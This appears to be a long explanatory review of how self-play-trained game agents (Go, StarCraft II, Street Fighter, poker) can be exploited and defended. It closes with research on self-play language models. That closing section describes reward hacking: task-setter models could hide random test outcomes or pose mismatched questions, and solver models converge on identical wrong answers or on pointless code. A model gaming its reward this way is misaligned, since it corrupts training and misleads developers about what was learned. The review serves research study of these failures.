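The researchers trained a transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it matched the top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as its play improved. A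 much deeper transformer or a hybrid of the two designs might do better. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such a hybrid coped better with ring positions but still misjudged some.

The table compares the new attacks on each defence. The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended program | Visits | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attack's cost relative to the victim's training |
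|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring (ninth attacker) | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Ring (newcomer) | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

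The transformer's figure is so high because its own training was brief. The additional training against it cost less than the transformer had.

### Is self-play to blame?

The transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that only faces an opponent with the same strength and approach may stop exploring. It can settle on a method of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails badly on rings.

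I find this about half convincing as an explanation.

Self-play explains well why rings were missing from training, and several programs trained this way had the flaw. But the defended versions of KataGo practised on rings thousands of times, and what they learned didn't carry over to rings of a slightly different shape. Something about how the networks learn must also contribute. Similarly, the network in the Nim experiments missed a rule that its training games had covered.

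Even this isn't certain, because the practice games had little variety. Each attacker tended to build much the same ring in every game, so the network saw only about nine kinds of ring in nine rounds. It might have learned the general rule from a few hundred kinds.

Tseng and colleagues accept that the weakness could come from deep learning in general rather than self-play in particular. They had no equally strong Go program trained another way for comparison. A network trained on human games wouldn't settle the question either, because rings are rare in those games too.

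### The case for the defence

To learn these attacks, an attacker needs a victim that never changes, unrestricted use of the victim's network, and up to a million games or more. A program that its developers update regularly is harder to attack, as the drop from 65% to 3% after a single update shows. But the attacker that beat the updated KataGo needed only about 290 GPU-days of extra training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. People who know the trick need no access at all, and Pelrine's team reproduced several of the newer attacks by hand.

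Search also protects the defended programs more than it protected the original KataGo. After the nine rounds, the newcomer's win rate fell from 81% against 512 visits to 4% against 4,096, and its training had stopped making progress by then. A second newcomer's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. The defended program is still not safe with that much search, because the ninth attacker beat it even when it used far more. But attacks that work at any level of search have become harder to find.

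Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The bottleneck is finding new attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which the next section covers.

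KataGo's results against new attacks don't clearly show that it is becoming harder to exploit. Against 4,096 visits, the best new attacks won 47% of games in May 2023, 65% in December 2023 and 75% in May 2024, although the later attackers had more training. In May 2024, KataGo's developers also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack those because their software would have needed changes to run them, so their results don't show whether the larger networks handle rings any better.

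## Which training methods make agents harder to exploit?

The Go researchers trained KataGo against one new attacker at a time, and each time a later attacker found another way to beat it. A natural next step is to train against many different opponents at once and have some of them search for weaknesses throughout training.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind did this on a very large scale with AlphaStar, an agent for StarCraft II. In this real-time strategy game, each player builds an economy and commands up to hundreds of units, using one of three races with different units. An early version of AlphaStar had an obvious weakness, which the professional player MaNa exploited in a live match in January 2019. He kept flying a transport with a few units into its base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend each time, and MaNa used the delay to build a stronger army and win.

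Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind trained the final version in a league, a growing collection of learning agents and frozen copies of them. Twelve agents learned at the same time, in three roles:

- Three main agents, one per race, were the ones that would later play people. They trained against one another and against all the frozen players.
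- Three main exploiters played only the current main agents. They needed to beat those agents and nobody else.
- Six league exploiters played all the frozen players, looking for strategies that worked against the league as a whole.

A main exploiter added a frozen copy of itself to the league once it won often enough or had trained for long enough. As Zhang and colleagues note, it then went back to its starting policy, which gave it a chance to find a different weakness. The frozen copy stayed in the league, so the main agents kept facing its strategy until they could counter it. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat everyone.

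By the end the league had produced almost 900 players. A main agent that played them all equally often would waste most of its games on opponents it already beat. AlphaStar therefore used prioritised sampling, which picks opponents according to how often they win. If the agent beats opponent *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, it meets that opponent with probability

pᵢ = (1 − xᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − xⱼ)

AlphaStar also had a second weighting, xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which favours even matches. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, uses that one for a card game. With three possible opponents, the two rules give quite different schedules:

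| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Share of games, hardest first | Share of games, even matches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old copy | 95% | 4% | 13% |
| Recent copy | 60% | 30% | 64% |
| Exploiter | 10% | 67% | 24% |

The hardest-first rule spends two thirds of the games on the weakness the exploiter has found. This helps if the agent occasionally wins and can learn from those wins, but it wastes games if the agent always loses. The even-match rule avoids hopeless games, but taken literally, it would never schedule an opponent that always wins, so the agent would never fix that weakness. Ananda Kumar gives every opponent a small minimum weight, which prevents this.

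Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured strength by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
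| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest copy produced almost the highest rating, but that agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions. Adding old versions as opponents removed most of this forgetting without reducing the rating.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also measured exploitability with a score that compares whole leagues, where a higher score means less exploitable. That score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. These are large gains, but the opponents in these comparisons all came from the same family of training methods.

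AlphaStar also relied heavily on recordings of human games. It started by imitating the players, and its later training rewarded it for following human build orders and penalised it for straying too far from what it had learned by imitation. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 603 for the game's built-in elite bot. Much of the league's variety therefore came from people, so it is hard to know how well the same league would work in a game without such recordings.

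The final agents played anonymously on the official online ladder, against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. They ranked above 99.8% of rated players and won 61 of their last 90 games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these results don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. MaNa's trick took several minutes of watching how the agent responded, and few of the ladder opponents would have known they were playing a program with fixed habits.

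Results from inside the league provide some indirect evidence of robustness. The main exploiters did worse over time, and the main agents improved against held-out agents that had learned particular human strategies. But an exploiter that starts over and trains for a limited period may fail only because it runs out of time.

Running a league is also difficult with less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league, where a single training period for the exploiters would have taken more than ten days. Its developers instead used exploiters that keep supplying the main agent with opponents of about its own strength. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter a specific goal and found that this made exploiters much better at spotting weaknesses than letting them search freely.

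### Policy-space response oracles

A league relies on rules of thumb to decide who plays whom. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, from Lanctot and colleagues' 2017 paper, instead calculates which mixture of opponents is hardest to beat. In a two-player game it works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play every stored policy of one player against every stored policy of the other, and record the average results in a table.
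3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks one stored policy, and solve it for an equilibrium. This gives a probability for each policy.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policies to the store and go back to step 2. Stop when the new policies no longer do better than the old mixture.

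Suppose PSRO starts with both players always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the store, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. The best response to that is scissors. With all three stored, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that. PSRO therefore reaches zero exploitability after two additions, whereas fictitious play only approaches it.

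Both steps get harder in large games. Twenty policies per player require 400 pairings, and adding one more policy for each player requires another 41. In the worst case, PSRO must add nearly every possible policy before it reaches an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning can also miss a good response, in which case PSRO stops too early but appears to have converged.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains that a league's main agent tries to beat every policy in the pool, while PSRO trains only against the subset in the equilibrium mixture. In the example above, PSRO's second response trains only against paper, never against rock. This takes fewer games, but each individual policy may have large weaknesses, and only the mixture is hard to exploit.

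### Five methods in a fighting game

Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), compares leagues and PSRO with simpler methods on Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the character Ryu. Ding and three co-authors had developed the test for a 2024 paper, *FightLadder*.

The agents saw the screen image and could perform special moves with a single action. They trained separately for the left and right sides of the screen. For each method, the researchers then froze the highest-rated agent and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for each side.

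| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only against the computer player | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two learners | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
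| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league produced the highest rating on the left and PSRO the highest on the right, but new exploiters beat agents from every method. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, an agent that loses 94% of its games to an exploiter has an exploitability of at least 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 out of 1. Ding concludes that methods such as leagues and PSRO can improve robustness, since training only against the computer player gave worse results. The improvement is small, though, and with three runs per method, the differences among the two-player methods are mostly within the noise.

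The test is also a little unfair to fictitious self-play and PSRO, because their guarantees apply to a mixture of policies and the researchers attacked a single policy from each. But developers usually deploy a single network, so the attack is still realistic.

People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks well, even though the agents did some sensible things, such as blocking attacks. The Melee agent lost to a similarly cautious tactic, crouching at the edge of a stage, which takes less skill than the low kicks.

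These agents were not superhuman. Most were rated below the game's hardest built-in opponent, which had an Elo of 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right. A league with far more training might do better, but a high rating within a group of trained agents evidently isn't enough to make an agent hard to exploit.

### More opponents of the same kind

PSRO and leagues have many components, so it is difficult to tell how much of their effect comes from having more opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022) isolated that factor in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of *n* opponents that had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting weights. The protagonist trained for 25 million steps, as did each opponent. Czempin and Gleave then froze the protagonist and trained new attackers against it for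 up to 50 million steps.

In a competitive version of laser tag, one of the two games tested, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more steps as the population of training opponents grew, but each further increase helped less.

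The results of longer attacks are harder to interpret. With more training, attackers eventually outperformed the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, their average performance got worse after about 20 million steps, probably because the attackers' training was unstable. Comparing only the final results would therefore make self-play look safer, even though attackers beat the self-play agents sooner.

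In the other game, Simple Push, one agent knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first agent's movements. Attackers succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the agents could send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which an ideal player would ignore. Training with two opponents made the agent much more robust here, and larger populations of up to 16 brought no clear added benefit.

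Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many high-level strategies a game has than on the size of its state space. Simple Push has only a few such strategies. If this is right, a visually complicated game could still need only a small population of opponents, but the strategies in StarCraft are hard to count beforehand.

### Opponents that play differently

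A larger population may add little variety if all its members learn in the same way. The *ALPHA-KITTEN* experiments tested keeping some dissimilar opponents throughout training, which takes less compute than enlarging the population. They used the two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands in which a player loses by drawing an exploding kitten without a card to defuse it.

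Ananda Kumar trained agents with five recipes, each for 1.25 million games. Two of the recipes differed in only one setting. Both used a pool of 30 fixed opponents, including a random player, a rule-based bot and agents trained with five algorithms. Copies of the learner were added to the pool throughout training. In one recipe, the learner gradually came to play mostly against its copies. In the other, at least 40% of opponent choices had to be fixed opponents, and they made up close to 60% at the end of training.

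The table compares the best agents from these two recipes with the best from a third, which started by copying six versions of a single algorithm and drew its pool from that algorithm. The last column gives the agents' average place in a playoff among 20 trained agents.

| Recipe | Language models' wins | Wins against random play | Wins against rule-based bot | Average playoff place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
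| Varied pool | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Varied pool, at least 40% fixed opponents | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Single algorithm | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

Training with more games against fixed opponents made the agents better against outsiders but worse against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent trained mostly against its own copies learns to beat strong players that play like it, which are the opponents it meets in the playoff.

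This explanation is plausible, but each recipe had only one random seed, and the random player and the rule-based bot were already in the training pool. Only the two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, were unfamiliar opponents, and neither played well. Qwen won only half its games against the random player. The results therefore show that the agents became better at beating weak, unfamiliar opponents, but not that a skilled attacker would find them hard to beat.

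The trade-off may also be unnecessary. The playoff champion came from the single-algorithm recipe and won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The three agents with more fixed opponents won 92.5% to 92.8%, a tie given the number of games. The champion was undefeated in its 19 playoff matches, while those three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th.

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in an experiment with drones, where a pursuer tries to keep an evader within its field of view. With equal amounts of training, agents that trained only against the latest opponent had the best average results against other learned agents. However, a simple scripted pursuer kept those evaders in view 12% of the time, compared with about 5% for evaders trained with prioritised sampling. Early in training, it had kept the same evaders in view only 4% of the time, so more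 self-play made them worse against it. These results come from two training runs per method.

### Aiming for an equilibrium

Adding opponents works only if the right ones are in the pool. Some methods instead change the learning rule so that self-play settles near an equilibrium. DeepMind's DeepNash, introduced in 2022 for the board game Stratego, is the best-known example. In Stratego, two players command 40 pieces each and can't see the identity of the other's pieces until they fight. DeepNash repeats three steps:

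1. Fix a reference policy.
2. Train by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions more often than the reference policy does. The opponent receives whatever the player pays, so the game remains zero-sum.
3. When training settles down, make the resulting policy the new reference and start again.

The disc game from the section on cycles shows why this helps. In that game, ordinary self-play spirals away from the equilibrium at the centre. Suppose each agent also pays a penalty of half its squared distance from a reference point at (0.5, 0). Self-play now settles at (0.25, −0.25), where the pull towards the reference point exactly cancels the circling motion. This point is 0.35 from the centre, while the reference point was 0.5 away. Moving the reference point there and repeating shrinks the distance by the same factor each time, so after ten rounds it is below 0.02.

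The penalty alone would stop the agent from circling but leave it at the wrong point. Moving the reference brings it to the equilibrium. In a game as large as Stratego, neural networks only approximate each step, so the agent is no longer guaranteed to get there.

DeepNash won 84% of its ranked Stratego games on the online platform Gravon and placed among the platform's top three players of all time. In 2025, another self-play system, which also searched ahead during play, did much better, beating top human players by a wide margin. Its training cost only a few thousand dollars. These results suggest that aiming for an equilibrium doesn't have to sacrifice strength, even in a game with so much hidden information. But match results don't measure how exploitable either system is, and Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate that.

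### Learning to punish weak play

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it wins less than it could against a bad player. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to use its memory of earlier hands to find an opponent's habits. A transformer summarises each completed hand, including any cards the players revealed, then combines the summaries into a description of the session so far. The agent trained against the strongest of its past versions, a wider collection of older copies, and a set of hand-written weak players, such as one that almost always raises and another that nearly always folds.

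In Leduc poker, the agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the weak players from training and 1.16 against weak players it had never met. It won only 0.54 and 0.52 when its memory of earlier hands was blanked out. Its ability to exploit habits therefore carried over to new opponents, and about half its winnings depended on seeing their earlier play. In the simpler Kuhn poker, it won 0.38 against familiar weak players and 0.10 against new ones, compared with 0.09 and 0.03 without memory.

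An opponent could use this adaptation against the agent. Suppose that in a hypothetical poker match, a player folds 20 hands in a row, losing 1 big blind each time, until the agent learns to bet with anything. The player then starts calling with good cards and wins 5 big blinds per hand for the ten hands the agent needs to readjust, finishing 30 big blinds ahead. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot used a similar trick when it played as if it were weak.

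Murgoci and colleagues checked that the agent nearly broke even against a fixed equilibrium policy, and took this as evidence of sound play. This check can catch basic mistakes but can't rule out serious exploitability, because a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors. Nearly all the weak test players also followed fixed policies. One Kuhn poker player alternated between reckless betting and constant folding, but it switched every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did.

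A stronger test would be to train an attacker over whole sessions and reward it for its total winnings in each session. Such an attacker could learn to lose a few hands on purpose as bait, which an attacker rewarded only for the current hand would never learn to do.

### What the protection costs

Some of these methods cost far more than others, and the expensive ones haven't always protected agents better.

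| Method and game | Training cost | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's league, StarCraft II | 384 specialised chips for 44 days | Exploiters within the league became less successful |
| League, Street Fighter II | About 14 times the steps of two simple learners | New exploiters still won 94% |
| PSRO, Street Fighter II | About 4 times the steps of two simple learners | New exploiters still won 88–97% |
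| 80 opponents, laser tag | 81 times the steps of self-play | Attackers needed almost twice as long |
| More fixed opponents, Exploding Kittens | No extra games | Language models won half as often |
| AlphaExploitem, Leduc poker | 12 hours on one graphics processor per run | Not tested with a trained attacker |

In laser tag, the defence looks inefficient. Training the protagonist and its 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps in total, but this delayed the attackers by less than 15 million steps. Czempin and Gleave argue that the method can still be worthwhile if the defender has much more computing power than the attacker, or can limit how many games an attacker plays against the agent. They also point out that an agent that has stopped improving through self-play gains little from more of it, so training against a population is at least a way to use spare computing power.

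Nine of the twelve learning agents in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, so three quarters of its chips trained opponents instead of the agents DeepMind wanted. Keeping a few dissimilar opponents in the pool takes much less compute and seems worth trying first, although the evidence for it is limited.

### How to test an agent

Any test against trained attackers, held-out opponents or people gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. An attacker that wins only 40% of games in an even contest gives a bound of −0.2, which is useless because exploitability can't be negative.

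Training a new attacker against an agent is usually the most direct test of whether it can be exploited. The tester freezes the agent in the form people will use, including any search or mixture of policies, and trains several attackers with different random seeds and learning methods. In Melee, only one of two learning methods found the computer player's fatal habit. If an attacker loses every game, training it first against weaker versions of the agent may give it something to learn from, as it did in Go. The tester should report how much training each attacker needed.

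Bounds from real games also have statistical error. Suppose a tester tries 100 attackers that are each exactly as good as the agent, and gives each one 20 games. By luck alone, about two of them will win at least 15. The tester can avoid mistaking this for a weakness by testing the best attacker again in new games.

Held-out opponents test whether the agent can cope with styles it didn't train against. They take little compute to run, and they can reveal ordinary weaknesses that an exploiter misses because an easier trick already works. But they don't adapt to the agent, so even a large collection can miss a simple winning tactic. They also need to be new to the agent. Playing against the random player in Exploding Kittens is a good check that an agent can still beat it, but gives little evidence of how the agent would do against unfamiliar opponents. The agent's worst result against any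 one opponent is more informative than its average.

People can invent tactics that a reward-driven attacker would take a very long time to find. A public challenge should tell players that their opponent is a program, let them play many games against the same frozen agent and share what they find, and offer a prize for beating it. AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games had almost none of these features. OpenAI's 2017 event had most of them, and visitors found several weaknesses in a day.

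If people fail to beat an agent, that doesn't prove it is safe either. The public rarely beat OpenAI Five in the Arena, but its successor Rerun beat it almost every time. People are limited by their reflexes, and some attacks may be too precise for them to carry out. Running all three tests makes it less likely that the same weakness is missed by all of them. The highest reliable bound from any of the tests is the one to report.

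## Do language models trained by self-play fail in the same ways?

Language models trained by self-play show some of the failures from earlier sections, along with others that board games and video games can't produce. In Go, neither player can change the rules that decide who wins. But in some self-play methods for language models, one copy of the model writes the problem that another copy has to solve, so a player controls part of the game.

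Self-play for language models takes two main forms. In the first, two copies play an ordinary game by writing out their moves. In the second, one copy sets a task and another tries to solve it. A single network usually plays both roles, and instructions at the start of the text assign it one.

### Two copies playing a game

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The models wrote out reasoning before each move and got +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. After 400 training steps, the researchers tested them on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in maths and science.

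| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The largest gain, 10.5 percentage points, was in a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The last two models, which had already had further training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of the larger gains may come from learning to answer in a usable form. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model also produced a little over half the gain from self-play, raising its test average to 39.7%.

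Self-play did better than training against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse, and training against two fixed language models helped at first but then brought no further improvement. Against one of them, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the learner was exploiting its opponent's fixed habits. A learner whose overall skill was improving would also win more, so the lack of further progress on the reasoning tests is stronger evidence of exploitation.

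They also had to prevent a collapse that has no real counterpart in Melee or Go. Within 100 to 200 training steps, the model stopped reasoning before it moved. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The researchers blame noisy updates. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a network that plays both sides gets credit for wins that are partly due to moving first. To correct for this, the researchers keep a running average of results for each game and role, and subtract it from each new result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. With this correction, the model kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters of reasoning, and its score rose from 40% to 47%.

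### One copy setting tasks for another

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used the second form to train a programming model. A round goes like this:

1. The task-setter breaks a real software project, for example by deleting some of its code. It also removes the tests that would reveal the damage.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the project's tests passed before the change and that some now fail. If the task doesn't pass these checks, the task-setter gets −1 and the round ends.
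3. The solver makes eight attempts at a repair, using the missing tests as a description of what the code should do. Each attempt earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if not.
4. The task-setter's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed. It gets 1 − 1.8*s* if some succeed and some fail, and −0.8 if all of them succeed or all of them fail.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Task-setter's reward | Solver's average reward | Total |
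|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.80 |
| 1 | +0.78 | −0.75 | +0.03 |
| 2 | +0.55 | −0.50 | +0.05 |
| 6 | −0.35 | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| 8 | −0.80 | +1.00 | +0.20 |

As long as at least one attempt succeeds, this is close to a zero-sum game, because a harder bug raises the task-setter's reward and lowers the solver's. If every attempt fails, both are penalized, so both do better with a barely solvable task than with an impossible one. Without that penalty, the task-setter would get the highest reward by setting impossible tasks, which would teach the solver nothing.

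### A task the solver can't learn from

An appendix to the paper argues that a clever enough task-setter could keep its own reward at the maximum while the solver stops learning. The first step is to find the success rate that suits the task-setter best. If each of the eight attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the task-setter's expected reward is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

The last term is the expected cost of all eight attempts failing. The formula is highest when *p* is about 26%, where the reward averages 0.37. (Wei and colleagues read the best rate off a graph as around 20%, where the reward is only slightly lower.)

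The task-setter then needs a task that the solver completes 26% of the time, however good the solver becomes. The simplest such task has a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. No repair can change the solver's chance of passing, so the solver averages −0.49 and has nothing to learn. Game theorists would call this strategy dominant, meaning that it is the task-setter's best choice whatever the solver does.

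But it works only if the task-setter can write such a test. Wei and colleagues block the direct version by restoring the project's original test files before they judge a repair. The task-setter also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, however, and it might be able to hide the coin toss in either.

The argument gets weaker as the rules get stricter. If tests must always give the same result for the same code, the task-setter could calculate a pass or fail from the text of the submitted code, so that different repairs get different results. But a solver that submitted the same repair eight times would then pass every time or fail every time, and the task-setter would get −0.8. If the task-setter can't touch the tests at all, it could hide a random failure in the project's own code and scramble the rest, which works only if the solver can't unscramble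 it. The solver could also break the project completely. The task-setter would then lose its reward, though the solver would gain nothing. According to a footnote, this last version of the strategy is not technically dominant.

Nothing like this happened in the experiment. Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of the same model trained on tasks people had written or curated. Replacing the task-setter's reward with one based only on whether the bug was valid made almost no difference. The task-setter had therefore apparently learned little about controlling the solver's success rate, though longer training could change that.

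The appendix describes a related problem that seems more likely to me in practice. Suppose long multiplication is difficult for the solver. Whenever the solver improves, the task-setter can make the numbers longer, which keeps the success rate on target while the solver practises nothing else. This requires no hidden randomness and no understanding of the training set-up.

The experiment did show a milder kind of narrowness. When the instructions simply asked for bugs, the task-setter tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less from them. Asking the task-setter to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes gave better results. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on varied real projects and not letting the task-setter drift far from its instructions. So they don't want self-play to explore the rules of this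 game fully, although full exploration made it so successful in Go.

### Nonsense and wrong answers

Other projects encountered bad tasks during training. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a language model, the task-setter, write requests and another, the solver, respond. A reward model, a network that estimates how good a response is, scored each response. The solver received this score and the task-setter received its negative, so the game was zero-sum.

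In some runs, the game eventually degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help. This is much like exploiting a bug in a simulator, except that the flaw is in the reward model.

Kuba and colleagues added a second score, from 0 to 7, for the quality of the request and response together. Both players receive this score, so both benefit from a clear request with a useful answer, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The quality score had little effect on results, with the trained model beating its original version in 40.6% of comparisons with the score and 40.1% without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests reached 40.9%. Because ties were possible,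 the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, so all three methods improved it by similar amounts.

A task can also make sense but have the wrong answer. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the task-setter starts from an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead to it. The solver then searches for the answer. The task-setter gets a higher reward when the solver fails, so it can increase its reward by writing questions that don't match their answers.

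To prevent this, the researchers first give the solver the documents that the task-setter found, and discard the question if the solver still gets it wrong. The task-setter can get around this check. If it found five biographies, for example, it can ask which person was born first. The solver can answer that when it is given the five biographies, but not when it has to search for them, because the question doesn't say which people to compare. Adding a few unrelated documents to the ones the solver is given makes such questions less likely to pass.

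| Training | Average on simple questions | Average on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the task-setter's documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, self-play achieved almost nothing. The benefit on multi-step questions is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers added seven documents instead of four.

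Lu and colleagues also found that both roles need to learn. Across all the questions, the model averaged 41.5 before training, 44.2 when only the solver learned, 41.7 when only the task-setter learned, and 49.5 when both did. A solver facing a fixed task-setter soon answered about 90% of its questions correctly, and its scores on two separate tests then began to fall.

### What happens without a filter

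*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much self-play training depends on keeping bad tasks out. The task-setter writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. A filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same thing both times.

They combined the filter with different rewards. One kind of solver reward depends on whether an answer matches the program's true output. The other depends on agreement between answers. The solver gives 16 answers, and the reward for each is the share of the 16 that match it. The task-setter gets a higher reward when the solver fails, judged by either the true output or the output the task-setter claimed. The researchers also repeated the experiment in a small invented language in which a program can have only one possible output.

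| Task-setter judged by | Solver judged by | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
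| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every filtered run improved and every unfiltered run collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement among their answers learned to give the same wrong answer 16 times, which earns the maximum reward. Within about 200 steps, their reward was almost unrelated to whether they were right. Solvers graded against the true output failed because the training tasks filled up with programs whose output can change from one run to the next, so even a good prediction might be marked wrong.

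Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried is enough without the filter. That holds for Python, but in the invented language, solvers judged by the true output stayed near their starting level. That language can't express an ambiguous program, so it already excluded some of what the filter would remove. The test had 150 problems, so gaps of a few points in that column could be chance, but the drop from 53% to 18% is too large to be chance.

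Giving one role access to the truth can even make training worse. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, training collapsed faster with a task-setter judged by true outputs than with one judged by its own claims. The researchers think the task-setter judged by true outputs wrote cleaner programs, which made the solver's answers converge sooner.

They also tried letting through a fraction of the invalid programs while using agreement as the solver's reward. When 5% of the invalid programs got through, the gap between reward and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have had little warning of the drop to 0.4% at 40%.

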